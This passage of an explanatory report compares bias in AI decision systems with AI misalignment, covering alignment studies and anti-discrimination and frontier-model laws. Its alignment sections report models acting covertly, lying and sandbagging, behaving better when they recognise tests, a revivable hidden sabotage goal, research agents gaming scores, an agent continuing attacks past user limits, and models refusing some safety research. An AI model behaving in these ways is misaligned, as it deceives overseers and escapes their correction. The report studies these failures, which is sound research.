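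The side effects of editing activations varied by model. On a general knowledge test, Mistral Small's score fell from 79.92 to 79.82 percent, while Gemma-3 12B, another downloadable model, fell from 73.19 to 69.48 percent. The larger obstacle is that an employer renting a closed model can't edit its activations, so the provider would have to do it. The tests also covered only two races and two genders, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions.

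Newer models may need less correction. Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of 2026 models found almost no bias, but it did not use Karvonen and Marks' company descriptions, so it can't show whether models are still biased when given them. Prompting alone still looks like an unreliable way to reduce bias. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two prompting methods, and neither worked. Most of the models rated women as more qualified and hirable than men but recommended paying them less, so a correction that lowered women's ratings would have left the pay gap in place.

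### Whether bias is technically the easier problem

Bias in narrow classifiers is largely tractable on a technical level. Auditors can reliably detect gaps when they have good outcome data, and developers can often reduce a chosen gap with little loss of accuracy. Bias in language models is also tractable for simple, repeated decisions such as screening résumés, provided that someone tests the system in realistic conditions and can change more than the prompt. There is much less support for calling bias tractable in open-ended text, where researchers do not yet have a measure that reliably predicts it in ordinary use.

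The measured reductions also can't be used directly as values of r, the share of yearly harm that a bias programme removes. A 31 percent improvement in a measure of unequal errors would prevent 31 percent of the harm only if every organisation used the tool, the improvement lasted, and harm changed in proportion to that measure. In Amsterdam the improvement didn't last. The earlier assumption that r is 10 percent therefore isn't obviously too low, even though many laboratory results are larger.

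Better techniques would not remove the need to choose a fairness standard either. Engineers can calculate how many more reoffenders COMPAS would miss if it had equal false-positive rates, but they have no special authority to decide whether that tradeoff is acceptable. Some people will also reject every available standard. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, de Zwart, a critic of Smart Check, believed that no technical adjustment could remove the risk to welfare recipients' rights. Legislatures and courts regularly settle conflicts between ideas of fairness, so disagreements like this don't make bias intractable. But a city that buys a better algorithm still has to decide whose wrongful investigations are the greater injustice, or whether to use an algorithm at all.

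## How far misalignment can be measured and reduced

Alignment work follows much the same steps as Amsterdam's work on Smart Check, its welfare model. Developers specify how a model should behave, test for departures, train against the ones they find, inspect the model's internal workings, and check its behaviour again in use. But a language model may behave better when it detects a test, whereas Smart Check scored applicants the same way whether or not anyone was auditing it.

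### Specifying the intended behaviour

Nobody can write down the right response to every request, so developers mostly teach by example. Training from human feedback starts with a large set of requests, several answers to each, and people's choices between those answers. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, usually with the formula

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵈ),

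where d is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. If A scores 2 points higher, the formula predicts that people will choose it about 88 percent of the time. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The result is a model with different tendencies, but no list of rules that anyone could read and check.

Training from AI feedback works the same way, except that another language model makes most of the choices. This is cheaper and faster, but the trained model can pick up the other model's mistakes. Training on written principles starts with a document that describes good behaviour. An AI judge can compare answers against the document, or the developer can train the model to reason about the principles before it acts. The trained model usually follows the principles and can often cite them.

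All of these methods reward what a judge approves of, which may differ from what the developer wants. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

Safe behaviour is harder to specify for agents than for chatbots because agents act as well as answer. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) divides safe action into competence (doing the task), restraint (staying within the authority the user has granted) and resistance (rejecting an attacker's instructions). Common safety tests only record whether a model refuses or complies, so they don't measure restraint, which OpenAI's agents lacked in July. The paper argues that training cannot teach restraint if the model's input doesn't include what the user wants and has authorised. This is plausible when instructions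 are vague. But GPT-6 Astra sometimes continued its simulated attacks after testers had told it what was off limits, so missing information can't explain every failure of restraint.

### Testing for departures

The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). Each model worked as a research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory, where it had chances to do its tasks badly on purpose. The institute used Petri, a tool in which one language model tests another by playing the user and simulating the results of the tested model's actions. The scenarios varied the purpose of the research, the type of work, whether a person was supervising, and whether the research would change the assistant itself.

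An automated grader flagged some possible sabotage by the four models, which included GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5. People reviewed a sample of the flagged cases, and all of those were false alarms. Two of the Claude models often refused to help, for instance with research that would make models less autonomous. An open refusal is far less dangerous than hidden sabotage because the researcher can see it and give the work to someone else.

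Souly and colleagues do not treat the result as proof of safety. They tested only a limited set of scenarios, and a model might commit sabotage only when it is very confident that nobody will catch it.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a model fails independently with probability p in each run, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when n is about 3 ÷ p. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in 100,000 runs, a tester therefore needs about 300,000 runs without a failure, all similar to real use. If customers then gave the model a million tasks a day, it could still fail up to ten times a day.

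### Training against covert behaviour

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of training AI models not to scheme. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the researchers did not think current models capable of elaborate schemes, so they measured simpler covert actions such as lying, withholding information, breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on a test.

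"Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" describes a specification that prohibited covert actions and required openness. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, were trained to reason about it before acting. The training also included examples that discouraged the models from refusing harmless requests. The evaluation used 26 kinds of test in more than 180 environments, many very different from the training examples. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini, a reduction of about 97 percent for each.

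The reduction may be partly due to the models recognising the tests. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and did so more explicitly after the training. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning, and rarer when they added similar ones.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, but does so 10 percent of the time otherwise. If it recognises 96 percent of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 percent, even though the rate in real use could be 10 percent. Nobody has shown that o3 behaves like this. The experiments establish that recognising a test affects covert behaviour, but The Decoder gives no estimate of how much of the 97 percent this effect explains.

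The improvement was also fragile. In one experiment, the researchers gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical GPT-5. The training suppressed the goal, but hostile prompts could bring it back. In another, they trained a model for performance alone after its safety training, and covert actions increased again. Developers keep training their models to perform better, so they may have to repeat the safety training and the tests after each round.

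### Automating the search for fixes

Finding a training method that works takes researchers a lot of time. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an attempt by Anthropic and academic researchers to have AI agents do this work. The researchers chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, reward hacking, power-seeking, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Social bias was also one of the ten.

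For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote a description of it before seeing any results. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program measured the improvement on three to five tests:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

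A model that improved from 60 to 80 out of 100 would close half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closed 50 percent of the gap on one test and 8 percent on another, it would score 20 percent, whereas an ordinary average would be 29 percent. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

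The leading method for every failure improved results on another test the agents had never seen. Most improvements also appeared in Petri's simulated conversations, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts and probably benefited from some luck.

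Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. With about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent for alignment on the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full training. Meta's older Llama 2-Chat needed more than 1.4 million human comparisons. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for that score, which covers only those ten failures, so this is weak evidence that 2,400 examples could replace full alignment training.

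The agents sometimes cheated on the alignment research. A monitor caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that agents that optimize harder for high scores could cheat in more serious ways, such as tampering with the scoring.

### Fixes that fail outside the test

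A model that passes the usual tests can still misbehave in situations that resemble its training. Earlier research found that models trained to write code with security flaws also started lying and giving dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three proposed ways to stop a narrow bad habit from leading to bad behaviour in unrelated areas: mixing good examples into the bad data, training on good examples afterwards, and adding an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable in that context.

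All three appeared to work on ordinary questions. When 20 percent of GPT-4o's extra training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation, under 0.4 percent of its answers were misaligned. But when the researchers required answers to the same questions in a format resembling computer code, the rate rose to 22.3 percent. Training on 10,000 good examples afterwards worked much better, leaving a rate of 0.41 percent in the code format, though this was still about ten times the rate on ordinary questions.

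These experiments used older models and deliberately harmful data. Dubiński and colleagues note that the fixes are still useful because they often reduced misalignment in the code format too. Their results are relevant to real training because developers can accidentally mix some bad examples with far more good ones, and standard tests might not reveal the effect.

Other research also suggests that safe behaviour transfers poorly to new tasks. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on familiar tasks, but the safe teacher's behaviour was considerably harder to transfer to new ones. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a study in which human feedback corrected a misaligned model in conversation but not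 when it worked as an agent.

However, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that, in one training environment, models with earlier safety training were less likely to learn harmful behaviour than models of the same size without it. Safety training can therefore offer some protection against problems that appear later, but developers can't assume it will.

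### Inspecting the model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is computing without relying on what it writes. Researchers record the model's activations as it processes text. A simple formula called a probe can estimate whether the activations contain particular information, such as whether the text comes from a test. Researchers can also change the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes, as Karvonen and Marks did with race and gender.

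*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes to separate test prompts from real ones in six models. The probes scored above 0.7 on AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. A score of 0.7 shows that the models' internal states contain information about whether a prompt is a test, but a safety inspector would want a more reliable method.

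Interpretability might still help testers when a model recognises that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its activations so that it behaved as it would with real users. But the researchers knew what difference to look for because they had created it. Outside testers usually can't see or change the activations of the leading commercial models.

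### Whether models recognise tests

Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records as tests or real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. These figures measure recognition when prompted, and models may notice less on their own.

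Recognising a test also doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. This finding conflicts with the results for o3 and o4-mini, so the effect probably depends on the model and the task.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, found that openly telling models they were being tested had a large effect on their answers. He asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.72. When he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" to the prompt, the average fell to 7.29, and every model gave a lower rating.

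The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the probability of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceptive. They may have treated the sentence as a hint about the kind of answer the user wanted. Models in real tests are also rarely told so plainly that they are being tested.

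More realistic tests can make it harder for models to recognise that they are being tested. Souly and colleagues made their simulated laboratory resemble a real programming tool, and on ordinary tasks even the best model could distinguish it from real use only 62 percent of the time. The models still recognised many of the sabotage scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3 percent of cases when it reasoned before answering, and the Opus 4.5 preview in 17.1 percent. Some of this may be unavoidable, because an AI system rarely gets a chance to sabotage safety research in ordinary use. Bias tests are easier to disguise because a job application looks ordinary, and Vohra and Ravikiran hid their comparisons almost completely.

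*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

Developers can partly avoid the problem by monitoring real use, but they then find a failure only once it has begun. Researchers also report that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to their actions.

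### Comparing alignment with bias

Ground truth is sometimes clearer for alignment than for bias. In the coding tests with deliberately wrong answers, a model that passed had certainly cheated, while Amsterdam had to rely on its staff's subjective judgements about past cases. People also disagree less about the goal of alignment. Almost everyone thinks an agent shouldn't attack another company to pass a test, but reasonable people disagree about whether a court should equalise false-positive rates.

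The advantage disappears on tasks that nobody can reliably check, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many of them. AI systems doing this research could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and developers would wrongly believe that they had aligned the next model. This could happen even if no AI system was trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing failures that tests can already measure.

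Real outcomes provide more feedback about bias than about misalignment. A welfare office or bank makes thousands of similar decisions, and three months of real applications were enough to show that Amsterdam's correction had failed. Everyday misalignment provides feedback too, because programmers eventually notice code that does not work. To learn about catastrophes, developers can only study smaller failures and hope that the larger ones would have similar causes.

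Both bias and misalignment can do serious harm if they are discovered late. Compensation could not give the Dutch families back the years they spent in debt. But harm from a biased system usually grows with the number of decisions, so the authority can limit it by switching the system off. A misaligned agent with access to critical systems could do most of its damage before anyone noticed, so alignment methods may need to be much more reliable than methods for reducing bias. A 97 percent reduction in covert actions might be far too little for an agent that controls a power station, even though the same reduction in unfair rejections would be an excellent result for a hiring tool.

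Fewer organisations would have to change their methods to improve alignment than to reduce bias. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for frontier models in 2025. If such a company improves its training, all its customers benefit. Bias depends partly on the same companies, but also on thousands of employers, banks, hospitals and public offices that choose their own data, instructions and cut-offs.

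Having fewer organisations isn't always an advantage, though. A city that fixes its welfare model helps its residents even if no other city does, but with alignment, one careless developer could cause a disaster that affects everyone. Customers can also retrain many models, and the insecure-code experiments show how a small amount of bad data could introduce problems the original developer had avoided.

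### Ordinary engineering or an unsolved problem

One view is that alignment has become ordinary engineering. Developers find a failure, write a test for it, train against it and check that the improvement carries over. The automated study supports this view, since the same process worked on ten failures. The process could also become cheap. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the computing power for training, while the human researchers received $150. Chen and colleagues claim only that automating work on well-understood failures may soon be practical.

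The opposing view is that this work leaves the hard part of the problem unsolved. Developers can't train agents against a failure that nobody has thought to test for, and some failures may appear only when a model has worked alone for days. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* goes further and calls the current type of training "structurally incapable" of making agents' actions safe. Bengio and colleagues, more cautiously, describe alignment as an open scientific problem and consider it unclear whether current research will be enough for more capable systems. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within users' limits, which is a reason to take that doubt seriously.

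The engineering view is convincing for failures that people can define and provoke in a test. These failures look about as technically tractable as bias in narrow classifiers, and more tractable than bias in open-ended text. Calling the other failures "untouched" is too strong, because the training against covert actions changed behaviour in situations very different from the training examples. But nobody has shown that such methods work on a model that reliably recognises tests and is capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

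This makes it very hard to estimate s, the share by which an alignment programme would reduce the yearly probability of catastrophe. If most of the danger comes from failures that tests can already detect, s could be well above the 1 percent in the break-even example. If most of it comes from failures that tests miss, s could be close to zero even after a 97 percent improvement in the laboratory. Tests that models can't distinguish from real use would be worth paying for either way, because they would help show which assumption is closer to the truth.

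## What laws against algorithmic discrimination have achieved

A bias test helps job applicants only if someone has to run it and act on the result. A law can require both, but for it to reduce bias, its duties must cover the biased systems, organisations must comply, officials or courts must catch those that don't, and compliance must change who gets the job, the loan or the benefit.

### New York City's audit law

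In July 2023, New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses such software to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software.

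The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the software selects 50 men and 40 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If the software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median in place of the selection rate. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

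Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software. But the published figure might help a rejected applicant sue under older discrimination law, so employers have a reason not to publish it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more.

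In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job-seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not say that the other employers were breaking the law, because the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses the output to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

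The students searched only a few months after the law took effect and looked mostly at employers that recruit Cornell graduates. But a longer search by Gerchick and colleagues, which ran until November 2024, found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

### What the published audits are worth

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, and in 53 percent of them at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and in most cases no particular group consistently had low ratios.

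The unpublished results may be worse. In interviews for a companion to the Wright study, auditors told Groves and colleagues that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it.

Missing data is another problem, since 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose A known members of a group applied, the software selected S of them, and x other applicants did not state their group. The group's true selection rate must then lie between

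S ÷ (A + x) and (S + x) ÷ (A + x).

If 50 people of unknown sex had also applied in the earlier example, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 27 to 60 percent. With the men's rate still at 50 percent, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers divided them among the groups in proportion to the known applicants, the figure fell to 28 percent.

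Some audits did not measure the employer's own hiring. The law allows employers to pool their data, so a company's published results may include few or none of its own applicants. It also allows artificial test data when there are too few real records, and at least one auditor used randomly generated scores.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received very few. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while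 the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

The difference between 1 and 17 is somewhat encouraging, because it suggests the department could catch many more violations without new legal powers. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and it has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. But better checks of published audits would still miss employers that publish nothing and say the law doesn't cover them.

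Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring software for jobs in New York, but this would help applicants only if the people who replaced the software were less biased.

### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado tried to go further by making companies responsible for preventing discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. It required both developers and deployers (organisations that use a system) to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination (Cahill, 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). The law covered high-risk systems used for important decisions about education, jobs, loans, housing, insurance, healthcare, legal services and essential government services. Penalties could reach $20,000 per violation.

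Reasonable care is a standard of conduct, so a company could comply even if some bias remained, provided it had taken sensible precautions. These included impact assessments of how a system might discriminate and a policy for managing the risks. The law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, argued that many systems had biases "baked in" and that the state had to act because AI was changing faster than legislators could write rules. Technology companies and business groups thought the duties were unworkable, and some consumer advocates were critical too.

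The law never took effect. Legislators could not agree on how to amend it, so in August 2025 they postponed it from February to June 2026. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state, with four constitutional arguments:

- The law would violate free speech by forcing xAI to change what its chatbot Grok says and to publish statements about bias.
- It would regulate development that takes place entirely outside Colorado.
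- Terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" were too vague.
- It would deny equal protection, because it exempted unequal treatment intended to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law. It made a similar equal protection argument and objected that the law would force companies to consider race and sex when designing their systems.

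The equal-protection argument raises a real difficulty because some of the most effective methods of reducing bias treat groups differently. Chen and colleagues, for example, got their best results by adjusting decisions only for the disadvantaged group. But Colorado could have removed the diversity exemption and kept the rest of the law. The free-speech argument seems stronger for a general chatbot than for software that scores tenants, because landlords use scores to make decisions, not to express opinions. No court has ruled on any of these arguments. On 27 April a federal court approved an agreement in which the state's attorney general promised not to enforce the law until after a ruling on xAI's request to block it.

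### What Colorado kept

Colorado legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the General Assembly's official record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mostly replaces the duty to prevent discrimination with a duty to inform people about decisions.

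| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Impact assessments and risk policies | Required | Dropped |
| Disclosures to the attorney general | Required | Dropped, but companies must keep records for three years |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | In any consumer interaction | Only for systems that influence important decisions |
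| Correction of data and human review | Required | Kept in revised form |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

Under the new law, a company must give notice before it uses a system that influences an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it in plain language and describe the system's role. The person can then ask to correct factual mistakes in their data and to have a human reconsider the decision.

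The law defines human review quite strictly. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to change the decision, and look at the underlying evidence rather than simply accept the system's output. The reviewer must also be able to find out the main factors behind the output, which the Dutch officials checking childcare claims could not do. However, companies have to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the law exempts insurers that follow separate rules, as well as many healthcare decisions.

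These rights are better suited to correcting individual mistakes than to finding bias. A rejected applicant can correct a wrong employment date but has no right to correct a score or prediction. The American health algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs relied on spending records that could all have been accurate, so a right to correct them would not have helped. To find that kind of bias, someone has to compare many decisions across groups, which the new law does not require. Companies must keep records showing that they comply with the law, but those records need not include results by race or sex.

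The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, accused Colorado officials of again delaying protection from "real and documented harms" (Colorado Politics, *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules*, 2026). Defenders of the 2026 replacement law can answer that discrimination is still illegal under other Colorado laws, and that complying with the new law is no defence to a discrimination claim. The new law also requires courts to divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and generally voids contracts in which one agrees to pay for the other's discrimination. This could give software companies a stronger reason to test their products than a notice requirement would.

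Enforcement will probably be thin at first. The legislature gave the state's legal department $46,190 for the 2026–27 financial year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post, although the law applies for only half that year. The new rules themselves give people no right to sue. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026), a law firm's update, reports that the attorney general published draft rules in August and held a hearing on 26 October. Witnesses asked when a system "materially influences" a decision and what would count as meaningful human review. The court's pause also covers the replacement law, which could therefore take effect in January with no one able to enforce it.

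### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes stricter duties on high-risk systems than either Colorado law. Developers must manage risks throughout a system's life, check their data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Before selling a system, they must also assess whether it meets the requirements. Organisations that use a system must monitor it, and public bodies generally have to assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That could reduce the missing-data problem that weakened New York's audits.

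Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed sensitive areas, including hiring. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The European Commission argued that companies needed more time because the technical standards for compliance were not ready. This is a reasonable argument for a short delay, since vague duties can produce a lot of paperwork without making decisions fairer. But job applicants will wait 16 months longer for protection, and nobody yet knows whether the high-risk duties reduce bias.

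### Older discrimination law

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination whether a person or a computer makes the decision. It covers disparate impact as well as deliberate discrimination. If a hiring tool disadvantages a protected group, the employer must show that the tool is related to the job and necessary for the business.

The leading test is Mobley v. Workday, a case against the maker of widely used software for screening job applicants. According to National Law Review's *AI Employment Law*, Mobley applied for more than 150 jobs through Workday's system without success. In July 2024 the court allowed him to continue on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly handed over part of the screening to its software. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other older applicants to join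 his age-discrimination claim. A June 2026 ruling let the wider class-action claims go ahead, and the case is still undecided.

Many employers use the same few products, so if courts accept the agent theory, a single judgment against a vendor could change hiring at thousands of companies. New York's law, by contrast, puts all its duties on employers, most of whom lease their software and cannot see how it works. Lawsuits are slow, but they can also force a company to hand over data that it would never publish voluntarily.

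Applicants are also less likely to get help from the federal government. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes an April 2025 order by President Trump telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability for organisations that receive federal funding. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment law, had also withdrawn its guidance on AI. Applicants can still sue, because the order did not repeal Title VII. They mainly lost the help of an investigator with staff and legal powers that most of them lack.

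Some states moved in the opposite direction. New York State wrote disparate impact into its human rights law in December 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally. The Illinois law is closer to the aim of Colorado's original law than Colorado's replacement is. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that Illinois employers may not use postcodes as a substitute for race or another protected characteristic.

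### California's limits on automated firing

California has focused on giving people more control over automated decisions. On 30 September 2026 the state enacted the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect in July 2027. National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use* explains that employers will have to involve a human when they use automated systems to fire or discipline workers. An employer that relied mainly on such a system must also tell the worker that it did so, name a person to contact and explain how to request the relevant data.

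This protects people who already have jobs. For applicants, California has had rules on discrimination by automated systems since October 2025. Mondaq's *AI In Hiring* describes separate privacy rules that, from January 2027, require many businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions about hiring and pay. Connecticut passed a notice law in May 2026, but most of its requirements for employers start in October 2027.

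A human reviewer can catch obvious errors, such as a system that fires someone for missing work while on approved leave. It is less clear that a reviewer would reduce bias, since human recruiters were biased before they used software. A manager who approves every recommendation would add little. Neither the California nor the Connecticut law has been in force long enough to show what employers will do.

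### Proof, enforcement and political support

Notice laws entitle people to know that software assessed them, but not how it treated anyone else, so discrimination remains hard to prove. Even with good data, the four-fifths rule can miss a small but real gap. If GPT-3.5-turbo approved 50 percent of white applicants, its gap of 2.12 percentage points would give an impact ratio of 0.96, well above the threshold of 0.8. If it approved only 10 percent, the same gap would give a ratio of 0.79. Courts can consider other evidence, but a regulator that relied on the four-fifths rule would probably overlook a bias that denies thousands of people an interview.

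Enforcement is difficult mainly because so many organisations use these systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law covers half of the harm from biased systems, that organisations responsible for 20 percent of the covered harm comply, and that compliance prevents 30 percent of the harm they would have caused. The law would then prevent

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 3 percent

of the harm. In the earlier break-even example, this would reduce r from 10 to 3 percent and the break-even probability of catastrophe from 1 to 0.3 percent a year. If better inspections raised compliance to 80 percent, the law would prevent 12 percent of the harm without any change to its wording. Legislators could make inspections easier by requiring companies to send their audits to a public register, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, and by putting some duties on vendors.

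Money would do less to build political support. Colorado replaced its duty of care before it took effect, the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems days before most were due to start, and federal officials are trying to override some state AI laws. Legislators are still interested in the subject, since Colorado's replacement passed almost unanimously and several other states have adopted new rules. But many find it easier to agree on notices and human review than on requiring companies to measure and prevent discrimination. Efforts to reduce bias therefore have an advantage in existing law, but a smaller one than the number of statutes suggests.

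## What laws on frontier models have achieved

Alignment has no equivalent of Title VII, a general prohibition that courts have applied for decades, so legislators had to write new laws to govern frontier models. The European Union did so in 2024, California and New York in 2025, and Illinois in 2026. These laws should be much easier to enforce than a hiring law because they cover a handful of companies instead of thousands of employers. But they reduce risk only if they cover the companies that build dangerous models, those companies comply, someone can catch the ones that don't, and compliance makes the models safer.

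### What legislators removed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's first attempt, SB 1047, in February 2024. It aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models and included outside audits. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. In his veto message, Newsom also criticised the bill for regulating models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he then asked a group of experts to draft a framework for regulating frontier models.

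Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Legislators had weakened it before it passed. An earlier draft, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give a very young auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, legislators also made late changes that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made developers' risk assessments of models they use internally confidential.

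New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in a similar way. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) describes a bill that would have barred developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, removed the ban on risky deployment. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

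### Choosing which companies to cover

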